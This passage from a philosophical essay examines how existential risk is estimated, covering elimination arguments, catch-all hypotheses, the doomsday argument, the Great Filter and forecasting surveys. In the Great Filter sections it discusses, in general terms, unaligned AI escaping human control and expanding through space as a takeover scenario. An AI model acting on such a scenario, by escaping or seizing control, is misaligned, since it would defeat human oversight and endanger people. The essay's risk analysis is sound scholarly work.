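Semmelweis had to explain a difference that was too large and had lasted too long to be a coincidence. No existential catastrophe has happened, so researchers have no comparable set of deaths that must have a cause. Bird discusses the possibility of coincidence in his other example, AIDS. When doctors in the United States reported clusters of rare illnesses in 1981, it was still possible that the cases had no common cause. As doctors counted more cases, chance became too improbable an explanation. The high-risk assumption excludes the corresponding possibility,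 that nothing on the list is a real danger, without any such count.

How strongly elimination points to what is left also depends on how often the checks miss something. Suppose a fact-checker passes the first 49 sentences of the 50-sentence book, but she misses one error in ten and never rejects a true sentence. The author then learns that the book contains an error. If each sentence began with a 1 per cent chance of being false, the unchecked sentence now has only about a 17 per cent chance of being false, because a missed error could be in any of the other 49. Even if the checker misses only one error in a hundred, the chance is 67 per cent.

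Occasional misses matter less when there are fewer items to check. In the invented case of ten equally suspect causes, research that misses one real danger in ten raises the probability of the tenth cause to 54 per cent under the high-risk assumption, instead of 100. The reliability of research on asteroids, climate and nuclear war has to be judged separately for each field.

### Is the list complete?

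In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected to inference to the best explanation, the practice of believing whichever available hypothesis best explains the evidence. The best available hypothesis may be only "the best of a bad lot", because people can't examine hypotheses that nobody has thought of. To believe it, he argued, they must already think that the hypotheses they are comparing more likely than not include the true one.

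Van Fraassen considered the reply that we have to choose something, and answered that circumstances can force us to act on the best option we have, but not to believe it is a good one. He imagined a princess who must open one of several doors, with tigers behind all but one. From her choice we can infer only that she thought her door at least as likely as an average door to lead to freedom. If there might be a tiger behind every door, we can't infer even that. Similarly, trustees who must spend a foundation's money on existential risk might give most of it to work on AI risk because every other cause on their list looks less dangerous. Their choice would not show that they expected AI to end humanity, or that they had reason to.

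Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, distinguishes philosophers who revise inference to the best explanation to meet van Fraassen's objection from those who reject the objection. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots*, revises the method so that people may infer the best explanation only after they have justified beliefs about the whole set of easily available explanations, usually fairly late in an inquiry. By that standard, astronomers who have studied the objects that could strike Earth are better placed to argue by elimination than people assessing technologies that are still changing.

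Bird is less demanding. In his view, people can normally know that a list is complete if they have considered every explanation that could easily have been true. His example is the 2008 US presidential election. Just before the vote, people could know that only McCain or Obama could win, without investigating at length the chances of Ralph Nader, a minor candidate. Bird's standard helps here only if unforeseen causes are as remote a possibility as a Nader victory. Ord's figures imply that they are not, since he puts the risk from unforeseen human-made causes at about 33 times the risk from nuclear war.

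The history of science gives another reason for caution. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that past scientists often failed to think of serious theories that fitted their evidence, and that present scientists probably do too. He calls these theories unconceived alternatives. *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* illustrates his argument with general relativity, which can explain all the data Newton had, though Einstein did not conceive it until the twentieth century.

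Stanford's conclusion is open to dispute. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019) argues that the historical record does not show that plausible alternatives exist in any particular field, but that people who believe a theory need evidence that such alternatives are unlikely. An argument by elimination needs the same evidence, even if Stanford is wrong about the history. For existential risk, the history of the list of known causes is discouraging. A careful person writing such a list in 1900 might have included comets and plagues, but would hardly have thought of nuclear winter or engineered viruses.

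### A place for everything else

One way to deal with missing hypotheses is to add a single catch-all hypothesis, "something we haven't listed", that covers them all. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded bayesianism* (2022) traces the underlying ideas to the philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1963, and Abner Shimony, in 1970. It examines a modern method for adding new hypotheses while learning from evidence, finds that the method can fail to settle on the true hypothesis, and proposes a repair.

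The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives a medical example. Before researchers discover a disease, doctors can include it among the possible causes of a patient's symptoms only under "some other cause". After the discovery, they can give it its own probability, taken from the probability of that catch-all.

Ord's catch-all entry for unforeseen human-made causes works in the same way. Suppose someone identifies a new danger next year, and Ord judges that it has a 1 in 50 chance of causing an existential catastrophe. If the entry was meant to cover such dangers, he should subtract the 1 in 50 from his 1 in 30, which leaves 1 in 75 for the entry and keeps his total the same. If he instead added the 1 in 50 to his total, he would be admitting that the entry had been too small.

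But it is hard to say how large a catch-all should be. The statisticians George Barnard and Dennis Lindley disagreed about this in a discussion reproduced in *G.A. Barnard* (2015), a post on a statistics blog. Lindley was willing to set aside a probability, ε, for hypotheses that nobody had yet proposed, and to divide the rest among the known ones. Barnard objected that ε could be anything up to 1, even though mathematicians usually use the letter for something very small. Lindley replied that he didn't care what ε was, as long as it was not 1.

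Lindley's approach is enough for comparing known hypotheses. If AI is three times as probable a cause of catastrophe as engineered pandemics, it remains so whatever ε is. But to know how probable either one is, we have to choose a value for ε, so Barnard's complaint matters for existential risk. Under the high-risk assumption, setting ε close to zero puts nearly all the probability on the causes people have already named.

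The argument that risk moves to the inscrutable causes has a complete list of causes by definition, because any unforeseen cause counts as inscrutable. But it then shows only that some cause in that group is a real danger. That cause might be AI, an engineered pathogen or something nobody has imagined.

### Dividing what is left

Researchers looking for the cause of AIDS also narrowed the possibilities to a group, in their case viruses. Early suspicion fell on recreational drugs and repeated sexually transmitted infections. Then haemophiliacs and people who had received blood transfusions developed the disease, including a twenty-month-old baby. This pointed to an infection carried in blood. Haemophiliacs had caught it from a clotting agent that manufacturers filtered, which removed bacteria, fungi and protozoa but not viruses.

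A virus was the most probable remaining explanation, because other agents small enough to pass through the filter were rare. Bird thinks the researchers still did not know that the cause was a virus, since the evidence left open other filterable agents, perhaps of an undiscovered kind. In his account, they established that it was a virus when Luc Montagnier isolated a particular one in 1983. Elimination had narrowed Montagnier's search, but he needed direct evidence to identify the cause.

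Semmelweis went further than his evidence allowed. He had shown that something on the students' hands explained the difference between the wards. He insisted that it was matter from corpses, and that the same kind of matter caused every case of childbed fever, even in women no student had touched. Bird thinks this was one reason Semmelweis failed to persuade other doctors. Moving from "some inscrutable cause is dangerous" to "AI is dangerous" is a similar leap.

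Ruling out a cause leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, unless the finding is also evidence about them. In Ord's table, AI is three times as probable a cause as engineered pandemics, and ruling out nuclear war and climate change would not by itself change that ratio. How the remaining probability is divided among the inscrutable causes therefore depends on the probabilities people gave each one beforehand.

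Suppose three people rule out every scrutable cause. One uses Ord's estimates for the inscrutable causes, and the other two use invented ones. The table below gives the probability each person would assign to the remaining causes, conditional on an existential catastrophe happening this century.

| Estimates before conditioning on a catastrophe | AI | Engineered pandemics | Other inscrutable causes |
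|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's: AI 10%, pandemics 3.3%, others 5.3% | 54% | 18% | 29% |
| AI 1%, pandemics 5%, others 4% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| AI 1%, pandemics 1%, others 8% | 10% | 10% | 80% |

(The first row adds up to 101 per cent because of rounding.) All three people accept the same exclusions and suppose that a catastrophe happens. They still disagree about which cause would most probably be responsible, and more research on asteroids couldn't settle their disagreement.

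Someone with no idea how to set the initial probabilities might divide the probability equally among the causes that remain. With three entries for AI, engineered pathogens and unforeseen causes, AI would get a third. If she listed engineered viruses and engineered bacteria separately, AI would get only a quarter, though she had learned nothing about it. If she then split AI into accidents and deliberate misuse, the two AI entries together would get two fifths. Under equal division, the probability of AI catastrophe therefore depends on how she writes the list. To defend a particular probability, she would need evidence or arguments about what AI systems could do and how people might lose control of them.

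## Is there evidence of high total risk that does not come from adding up causes?

Arguments about AI systems and pathogens can help divide the total risk among the remaining causes, but they cannot show that the total is large. Anyone who still assumes the total is high after ruling out so many causes needs evidence of danger that did not come from the list of causes.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, distinguished two ways of estimating humanity's chances. The direct way is to assign a probability to each possible disaster and add up the results, much as Ord later did. The indirect way starts from general features of the world, such as the absence of visible alien life. Bostrom thought that there were only a small number of indirect arguments, but that they were important because they need few guesses about how particular technologies will develop.

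His lists of possible disasters included an entry called "Something unforeseen", because he thought it foolish to be confident that anyone had already imagined every significant risk. Such an entry still belongs to the direct method, because its probability is added to the others, and anyone who gives it a high probability needs a reason from outside that sum.

Bostrom concluded that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. He gave no date by which the disaster would happen, and he reached the figure by weighing the indirect arguments together with his views on particular technologies, without showing how much each contributed. His figure is therefore not independent evidence for the total. Some published totals have even less support. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, used an extinction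 risk of 0.1 per cent a year (9.5 per cent a century), but only as an assumption for calculating how to value the future. Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, judged that none of the high estimates of extinction risk then in circulation rested on a rigorous method.

### The doomsday argument

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised the best-known indirect argument in 1983, and the philosopher John Leslie later championed it. It starts from a person's birth rank, her place in the birth order of all humans who will ever live. Roughly 100 billion people have lived so far, so someone alive today has a rank of about 100 billion.

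Suppose humanity either ends fairly soon, after 200 billion people have lived, or lasts much longer, until 200 trillion have lived. If a person can treat herself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, her chance of having her particular birth rank is 1 in 200 billion in the first case and 1 in 200 trillion in the second. Her rank is 1,000 times more probable if humanity ends early, which is a Bayes factor of 1,000 in favour of an early end.

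| Probability of a short future before considering birth rank | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99.1% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 9.1% |
| 0.0001% (1 in a million) | 0.1% |

Carter and Leslie's argument multiplies whatever odds a person already had. For most people, those odds come from thinking about asteroids, wars and new technologies, so this version depends on the per-cause estimates. If researchers rule out enough causes to lower someone's starting estimate from 1 per cent to 1 in a million, the argument raises it to 1 in 1,000 instead of 91 per cent.

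But the multiplier depends on the size of the future one imagines. Someone who thinks humanity might settle the galaxy would use a much larger number than 200 trillion. If the long future holds a billion times as many people as the short one, even a starting estimate of 1 in a million rises to 99.9 per cent. Many people take that result as a sign that the argument contains a mistake.

Even a sound doomsday argument would provide little evidence about whether humanity will end this century. At roughly current birth rates, the total number of people ever born would reach 200 billion in about 800 years. If humanity ended in 100 years, the total would be about 112 billion. The larger total is only 1.8 times the smaller, so a person's birth rank hardly favours an end this century over an end in the year 2800.

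In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a version that needs no starting estimate. He assumed that we observe humanity at a random point in its history. The chance that humanity's future is smaller than a fraction f of its past is then f / (1 + f). Another 12 billion births in the next hundred years would add 12 per cent to the number of people who have lived so far, which gives about an 11 per cent chance that humanity ends within that time. But we could equally well count years. Our species is at least 200,000 years old, so another century adds at most 0.05 per cent, which gives a chance of about 1 in 2,000. Counting people gives a risk about 200 times as high as counting years, and the assumption of a random point gives no reason to choose one over the other.

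Gott's version is independent of the per-cause estimates. If scientists proved every cause on Ord's list harmless, its figure of 11 per cent would not change. This makes the figure hard to believe, because good evidence that nothing can kill everyone this century should lower our estimate of the risk.

Some critics of the doomsday argument deny that a person can treat herself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. Others ask whether "everyone" means humans, any thinking beings, or only people who know enough to consider the question. The most common objection relies on the self-indication assumption (SIA), which treats a person's existence as evidence for a populous world, because a world with more people had more chances to include her. Under SIA, she should multiply the odds of the long future by 1,000 before she considers her rank. Her rank then multiplies the odds of the short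 future by 1,000, so she ends up with the odds she started with.

*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the doomsday argument, along with some stranger conclusions. But SIA has strange consequences too. If two theories of the universe fit the observations equally well, and one implies a trillion times as many people as the other, someone who accepts SIA should consider the populous theory a trillion times as probable without doing any experiments. Bostrom has argued against SIA, but in 2002 he also thought the doomsday argument fails in our case because some conditions for applying it do not hold. With so little agreement on whether the multiplier is 1,000 or 1, the doomsday argument only weakly supports a high total.

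The doomsday argument also does not point to any particular cause. It multiplies the probability of every early end to humanity by the same factor, so AI's share of the total stays the same. AI may be an exception, because AI systems might themselves count as observers, as Katja Grace, who later co-founded the research group AI Impacts, pointed out in *SIA says AI is no big threat*. If they do, the argument counts heavily against a future in which AI replaces humanity and spreads through space, because that future would contain a vast number of observers. If they do not, the argument counts heavily in favour of that future.

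### The Great Filter

Astronomy provides a different kind of evidence. In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) observed that life on Earth spreads wherever it can, and that our descendants could plausibly spread through the galaxy within a million years at most. Civilisations elsewhere should have been able to do the same, and would have left visible marks on stars and planets. Yet everything astronomers see looks dead. Hanson concluded that some step between lifeless matter and a civilisation spreading through space must be extremely improbable. He listed nine steps on that path, including the first self-copying molecules, complex cells, sexual reproduction, tool-using animals with large brains, and the final expansion.

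If the improbable step was an early one, such as the origin of life, humanity has already passed it. If it comes between our present stage and expansion into space, almost every civilisation that reached our stage has failed, and ours will probably fail too. Hanson inferred that optimism about our future conflicts with optimism about how easily life evolves, so he thought evidence of aliens would probably be bad news. Bostrom agreed, and wrote in 2002 that it would be especially depressing to find multicellular life that had evolved independently on another planet.

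A filter ahead of us would have to stop nearly every civilisation. Suppose a million civilisations within view have reached our stage. If 99 per cent of them destroyed themselves, 10,000 would be left to spread, and astronomers would expect to see the results. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord make this point in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), and add that such explanations depend on bold claims about how all aliens behave. Seeing no civilisations would be unsurprising only if each of the million had a chance of about 1 in a million or less of spreading. Hanson gave a far lower figure in a mailing-list message, *Re: The Great Filter* (1996), where he wrote that a filter ahead would leave us a 1 in 10^20 chance of starting a wave of colonisation.

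To act as a Great Filter, a disaster would have to end civilisations for good. Centauri Dreams' *The ‘Great Filter’ Tackles Fermi* (2008) describes how Bostrom applied this to the fall of Rome in his article "Where Are They?". Rome's fall would not qualify, because a thousand years of decline is short compared with the millions of years a civilisation might last.

We see no signs of alien civilizations, and this evidence does not depend on estimates of the risk from each cause. Hanson reasoned that if the Great Filter is ahead of us, at least one disaster scenario must be "much more probable than it otherwise looks". This is close to the high-risk assumption, and here an observation supports it.

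The danger from a filter ahead could be spread over many centuries, so the risk in this one need not be high. Suppose humanity has a 1 in 10^20 chance of lasting a million years, and the risk is constant throughout. The risk per century is then about 0.5 per cent. If humanity instead has to survive only three centuries before it starts to spread, the same overall odds make a catastrophe this century almost certain. A filter ahead might also involve no catastrophe of the usual kind. Travel between stars could be too difficult, and civilisations might live for millions of years without anyone else noticing them.

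### Why AI fits the filter badly

The Great Filter offers a test of the argument that risk moves to the causes we cannot assess, and the result is a problem for those who worry most about AI. If the filter is ahead of us, something must stop nearly every civilisation that reaches our stage. Unaligned AI is usually expected to escape human control and reorganise as much of the universe as it can reach. Grace noted in *SIA says AI is no big threat* that the machines of a civilisation that built such a system would have passed through the filter and become visible, and we see no such machines.

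So AI of this kind can't be the filter, and the danger must come from something else. If we remove AI from Ord's table and still assume that a catastrophe happens, engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made causes each get about 37 per cent of the probability.

*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a blog post, argues that the more confident someone is that the filter is ahead, the less she should regard unfriendly AI (UFAI) as the main risk. If she is confident that AI is the main risk, she should think that most of the filter is behind us. The post credits Grace with a fuller treatment. One commenter inferred that if the filter is late, some unidentified danger is much more likely than an AI takeover. Another suggested a physics experiment that every technological civilisation eventually performs and none survives. An unforeseen cause like that fits the filter better than a war or a pandemic,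 because it would not depend on a civilisation's politics or biology.

Other commenters suggested ways that AI could still be the filter. An AI might destroy its makers and then have no interest in expanding. Or AI civilisations might expand at almost the speed of light, so that nobody could see them until shortly before they arrived. One reply to the second suggestion was that if such expansion were common, it would have overtaken most planets long ago, and few civilisations would appear as late as ours and still see no sign of others. The first suggestion is harder to dismiss, but it requires almost every AI in the universe not to expand.

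None of this is a problem for someone who believes the filter is behind us. Life might arise on very few planets, and the few civilisations that do appear might still have a 1 in 10 chance of losing control of their AI. But Grace thought the silent sky should make everyone less confident that an AI will take over and then expand, because that would require the whole filter to be behind us, and some of it could be ahead.

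### How surprising is the silence?

The silent sky is stronger evidence for a filter ahead if we were less likely to be alone anyway. Suppose that, before looking at the sky, someone puts a 50 per cent probability on intelligent life being extremely rare, 45 per cent on its being common and spreading visibly, and 5 per cent on its being common but almost always stopped at about our stage. Seeing nothing rules out the second possibility. The remaining two are in the ratio 50 to 5, so the probability of a filter ahead rises from 5 per cent to about 9, a Bayes factor of 1.9. If she had started with only 5 per cent on intelligent life being extremely rare and 90 per cent on its being common and visible, the same observation would have raised the probability of a filter ahead from 5 per cent to 50, a Bayes factor of 19.

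Sandberg and colleagues argue that her first set of numbers is the more reasonable kind. Scientists usually estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate of star formation, the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears, and the average lifetime of a detectable civilisation. Most people enter a single best guess for each factor and get a large answer, which makes it puzzling that we have detected no other civilisations.

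To show what is wrong with this, Sandberg and colleagues imagine nine factors that, multiplied together, give the probability of intelligent life at any one star. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. Using the average value of 0.1 for all nine gives a probability of 1 in a billion per star, or an expected 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. An empty galaxy then seems practically impossible. But when a computer draws the nine factors at random many times, the galaxy is empty in about 21 per cent of cases, because several factors are sometimes small at once, which makes their product tiny.

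The real uncertainty is much wider. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that it spans at least 200 orders of magnitude for how often life begins, because nobody knows how improbable the first steps from chemistry to biology were. Using ranges like these in the Drake equation, they found a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. When they instead recombined other scientists' published guesses for each factor, the chances were 30 and 10 per cent.

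An observation that was already 38 to 52 per cent probable can't be strong evidence for anything, because its Bayes factor in favour of a previously improbable danger is at most about 2.6. Even if we counted all of that as evidence of danger this century, it would raise the probability of the tenth cause in the invented example, after nine exclusions, from 10 to only about 22 per cent.

The silence also changes the estimates of some factors much more than others. Sandberg and colleagues found that it lowered the middle estimate for the fraction of planets with life by a factor of 7 to 10^37, depending on how they modelled the search for aliens. The middle estimate for the lifetime of a civilisation started at 1 million years and never fell below 450,000. They concluded that the silence gives only very weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct. Ord, a co-author, therefore cannot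 base his total of 1 in 6 on the Great Filter.

Their conclusion could change if biologists narrowed the uncertainty about the early steps to less than seven orders of magnitude, because the silence would then be stronger evidence about our future. Finding life on Mars that arose independently would have a similar effect, because it would show that one of the early steps is easier than we thought.

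### Counting observers again

The self-indication assumption (SIA), which cancels the doomsday argument, makes the Great Filter far more threatening. Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, imagined universes with the filter in different places. Hardly any planets produce beings like us if the filter comes early, but many do if it comes late, and those beings fail afterwards. SIA favours universes that contain more beings in our situation, so someone who accepts it should conclude that the filter is probably ahead of us.

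In the example with a 50 per cent chance that life is rare, suppose that the late-filter universe contains a million times as many civilisations at our stage as the rare-life universe. SIA then changes the odds from 50 to 5 against a late filter to 100,000 to 1 in favour of one. Hanson, who had argued for self-indication, reported the result in *Very Bad News*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias.

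*SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* discusses the puzzle of how the same assumption can remove one doomsday argument and create another. In the first argument, the short and long futures each contain one person with a given birth rank, so counting people with that rank favours neither future. In the second, the number of planets at our stage differs enormously between the universes, so counting them favours the universe with more.

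Rejecting SIA does not entirely remove the problem. The abstract of Grace's thesis, quoted in Synthetic Zero's *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015), compares three principles for this kind of reasoning, at most one of which can be correct. If there is a Great Filter, two of them reliably imply that people have underestimated the risk of extinction. The third, on which people should reason as if they were randomly drawn from a group of observers, gives different results under some conditions.

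*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* gives those who accept SIA a way to avoid the doomsday conclusion. A civilisation that survived and spread could run computer simulations containing far more people in our apparent position than all the doomed planets combined. Counting observers would then favour the conclusion that we live in one of these simulations. Bostrom had included simulations among his indirect arguments in 2002, but as grounds for pessimism. One way to avoid concluding that we are simulated is to suppose that civilisations almost never last long enough to run such simulations.

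The silent sky could therefore justify near certainty of eventual failure under SIA, but it justifies only a small increase in estimated risk without SIA. Philosophers have not settled whether to accept SIA. Someone who gives it some credence has a reason to raise their estimate of total risk, though not by a definite amount, and the increase would apply to dangers that leave no visible trace in space.

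### The urn of inventions

Bostrom returned to unforeseen dangers in a 2019 essay, "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". He compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials. Physicists in the 1930s could not have known that nuclear weapons would need rare materials and large factories, and if common materials had been enough, nobody could have undone the discovery.

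The hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, some set of inventions will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventing misuse and at acting together. Bostrom did not say when this would happen, and he counted the death of 15 per cent of the world's people as devastation, which is far short of an existential catastrophe. Someone could therefore accept the hypothesis and still put the existential risk for this century at almost any level.

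We could estimate the chance of drawing a black ball from the draws so far if we assumed that every proportion of black balls was equally credible at the start. After n draws without a black ball, the chance of at least one in the next m draws would then be m / (n + m + 1). Suppose humanity has made 1,000 major inventions without a black ball. The chance of drawing one this century would be about 9 per cent if it makes another 100, and about 50 per cent if it makes another 1,000.

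Most of the risk in these figures comes from the starting assumption that every proportion of black balls is equally credible, which gives an urn half full of black balls the same weight as one with hardly any. Someone who starts out believing that at most 1 invention in 100,000 is a black ball would put the risk from 1,000 more at 1 per cent or less. Choosing between these starting points requires thinking about how inventions could destroy a civilisation, which means estimating particular causes again. The figures therefore don't provide the independent total that the high-risk assumption requires.

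The history of the list may be better evidence. Most of the dangers that researchers now discuss depend on science that did not exist a century ago. This is a good reason to think that today's list is incomplete, but a much weaker one to think that the missing dangers are deadly, because none of the dangers discovered in the past century has ended humanity, and at least one never could have. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's designers worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom counts this as the first human-made existential risk because nobody could be sure at the time that it would not happen, though scientists now know that it was physically impossible.

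The same history is a poor guide to which new technology to fear. In 2002, Bostrom ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct and put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a simulation in which we live, and badly programmed superintelligence. In 2020, Ord put unaligned AI at the top of his table and grouped nanotechnology with other risks in a single entry of 1 in 50. Someone who reasoned in 2002 that new technology must contain a serious danger, and used Bostrom's ranking to identify it, would have chosen nanotechnology. Evidence from the pace of invention therefore supports a higher probability for human-made causes as a group, including those nobody has yet foreseen, without changing their relative probabilities.

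### Two thousand centuries of survival

There is also indirect evidence that total risk is low. *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries, and would probably not have done so if the risk had been high throughout.

| Risk of natural extinction per century | Chance of surviving 2,000 centuries |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 540 million |
| 0.5% | 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.1% | 13.5% |
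| 0.01% | 82% |

In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used reasoning of this kind to set an upper bound on the rate at which natural causes could drive humanity extinct. The method doesn't need a complete list of causes. It covers asteroids and supervolcanoes, but also natural dangers that nobody has thought of, because an unknown disease or an unknown kind of stellar explosion would have threatened our ancestors too. Someone who put the total natural risk at 1 per cent a century would have to lower that estimate. The lifespans of other mammal species, which earlier gave a rough figure of 1 in 2,000 for this century, also suggest a lower risk.

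The bound applies only to dangers that have been present all along. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years, and the engineered pathogens and AI systems that Ord worried about most lack even that record. Bostrom wrote in *Existential Risk* (2013) that our longevity gives no strong grounds for optimism about threats we have no record of surviving.

Humanity's survival in the 80 years since the first nuclear weapons is very weak evidence against a total like Ord's. A risk of 1 in 6 per century, spread evenly, would leave an 86 per cent chance of surviving 80 years, so survival would be only about 1.16 times as probable with no risk at all. Survival is stronger evidence against very high totals, because a risk of 90 per cent per century would have left only a 16 per cent chance of surviving this long.

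The record of survival thus does more to support premise 2 of the argument that the risk moves (that researchers have ruled out the scrutable causes) than to settle premise 1. It lowers the estimated risk from natural causes, known and unknown, to almost nothing, but barely changes the estimate for human-made causes, which make up nearly all of Ord's total.

### The anthropic shadow

Bostrom argued that our survival so far may give us no reason to expect to keep surviving. Even if natural disasters had wiped out life on most planets like Earth, any observers would still find themselves on a planet where life had survived. In 2010 Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom named a related effect the anthropic shadow. Disasters that would have prevented observers from existing cannot appear in those observers' past, so the historical record may make the worst disasters look rarer than they are.

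Imagine 100 planets on which intelligent life will develop unless something prevents it. Half of them suffer an enormous volcanic eruption, and nine out of ten such eruptions prevent intelligent life from ever developing. Intelligent life therefore develops on the 50 planets that had no eruption and on 5 that recovered from one. If scientists on these 55 planets study their rocks, only 9 per cent of the planets will show signs of an eruption, although half of the original 100 had one.

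The philosopher Teruji Thomas has argued against the claim that the shadow biases our estimates. Leslie's example of a prisoner facing a firing squad makes the disagreement easier to see. Fifty marksmen fire and all miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, since he would be dead. He still has excellent reason to suspect they missed on purpose, because his survival was far more probable if they did.

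Similarly, suppose that 90 in 100 planets like ours survive natural disasters if these are rare, but only 1 in 100 if they are common. Our survival then seems to favour rare disasters by 90 to 1. Bostrom doubts this because somebody would exist to observe their own survival in either case. Someone who accepts SIA can answer that 90 times as many observers would exist if disasters were rare, which restores the 90 to 1 ratio. But they must then also apply SIA to the absence of visible alien civilisations, where it implies that the Great Filter is probably ahead of us.

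Some of the evidence for low natural risk is less affected by the anthropic shadow. Craters on the Moon record impacts whether or not anyone on Earth survived them, and the extinction rates of other mammals do not depend on our survival. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors considered survivorship bias and judged it unlikely to change their bound. Bostrom suggested another check in 2002. If natural disasters often ended species like ours, perhaps we should expect to find ourselves at an earlier and more primitive stage of human history. He thought nobody could yet answer this properly, because the answer depends on which observers we should count.

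If the anthropic shadow does distort the record of past catastrophes, researchers would mainly need to raise their estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes and other ancient dangers, which they have dismissed because of that record. This would shift probability back to causes we can assess and slightly weaken the case for concentrating on AI.

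## Can surveys and forecasts supply the total?

Arguments from birth ranks, silent skies and past survival leave the total very uncertain. Another approach is to ask people to estimate it. If well-informed people agreed that this century was dangerous, someone who had ruled out most of the known causes might have a reason to keep her estimate of the total high, depending on how those people arrived at their answers.

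### The persuasion tournament

The most thorough attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* counts 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. They made forecasts alone, then joined teams, read each other's arguments and revised their forecasts.

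FRI could not base prizes for long-range forecasts on what happened, because it could not wait until 2100 to pay participants and nobody would be alive to collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, explains that for dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring. Participants predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and earned a better score the closer they came. FRI also gave prizes for good written arguments. The scoring on long-range questions therefore rewarded people for knowing others' opinions, and people who are good at that may or may not be good at predicting the future.

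FRI defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Neither is quite the same as an existential catastrophe, which for Ord includes a permanent worldwide tyranny. Humanity could also recover from many disasters that killed a tenth of its people.

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100, in per cent. The expert figure for each human-made cause or disease comes from specialists in that field.

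| Cause | Superforecasters, catastrophe | Superforecasters, extinction | Experts, catastrophe | Experts, extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13 | 0.38 | 12 | 3 |
| Nuclear war | 4 | 0.074 | 8 | 0.55 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8 | 0.01 | 3 | 1 |
| Natural pathogens | 1 | 0.0018 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Other natural causes | 0.05 | 0.0043 | 0.09 | at most 0.09 |
| Sum of the rows | 7.98 | 0.47 | 23.9 | about 4.6 |
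| Total, asked separately | 9.05 | 1 | 20 | 6 |

The expert totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A blog post, *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023), lists the experts' median forecasts for catastrophe from nuclear war and from natural causes. Some samples are tiny. FRI kept the deadliest pathogen questions out of the main tournament because it feared that written discussion would spread dangerous ideas, and only seven biorisk experts answered them in the survey afterwards.

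AI makes up 81 per cent of the sum in the superforecasters' column for extinction, against 53 per cent in Ord's table, although the superforecasters' total is only 1 per cent. This supports Pierson's remark that most of the worry can be about the hard-to-assess causes while the overall risk stays low. But in the superforecasters' column for catastrophe, half of the sum comes from nuclear war, which researchers have studied for decades. They thought nuclear war was the most likely cause of losing a tenth of humanity, but unlikely to kill nearly everyone.

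### Why the parts do not add up

The superforecasters' median extinction forecasts for the separate causes add up to about 47 per cent of the total they gave when FRI asked for it directly. The obvious explanation is that the remaining 53 per cent belongs to causes missing from the tournament's list, such as climate change, nanotechnology and anything unforeseen. That would mean superforecasters give such causes a larger share of the risk than Ord does, since his entries for causes outside the list make up about 29 per cent of his sum.

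But the medians for individual causes need not add up to the median total, even when the list of causes is complete. Suppose three forecasters consider three causes, and each puts 3 per cent on a different cause and zero on the other two. The median total is 3 per cent, but the median for each cause is zero. The medians can also add up to more than the total. If each forecaster instead puts zero on a different cause and 2 per cent on each of the other two, the medians add up to 6 per cent, but every forecaster's total is 4 per cent.

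Medians would add up exactly if the forecasters ranked in the same order on every cause, so that whoever was most worried about AI was also most worried about pathogens, and so on. FRI found roughly this pattern, as people with high estimates for AI tended to have high estimates for nuclear war and disease too. The way medians add may therefore explain only part of the gap.

A less flattering explanation is that someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may just write "1 per cent" without comparing it with her earlier answers. Williams found a similar mismatch in the forecasts about disease. Experts put the probability of extinction from an engineered pathogen a hundred times higher than superforecasters did, but the two groups gave fairly similar forecasts for laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons. She suggests that one or both groups may not be connecting their overall estimates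 with the events that would have to lead to extinction, though the experts may also have had other routes in mind.

The experts' forecasts of catastrophe make it hard to read the gap between the stated total and the sum of the rows as a measure of unlisted causes. Their rows add up to 23.9 per cent, but their stated total is 20. Allowing for overlap, as if the causes were independent, brings the sum down to about 22, which would still give unlisted causes an impossible probability of about minus 2 per cent. If the method fails there, it gives little reason to believe that superforecasters put half a per cent on dangers that FRI didn't name.

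### "Not one in 10,000"

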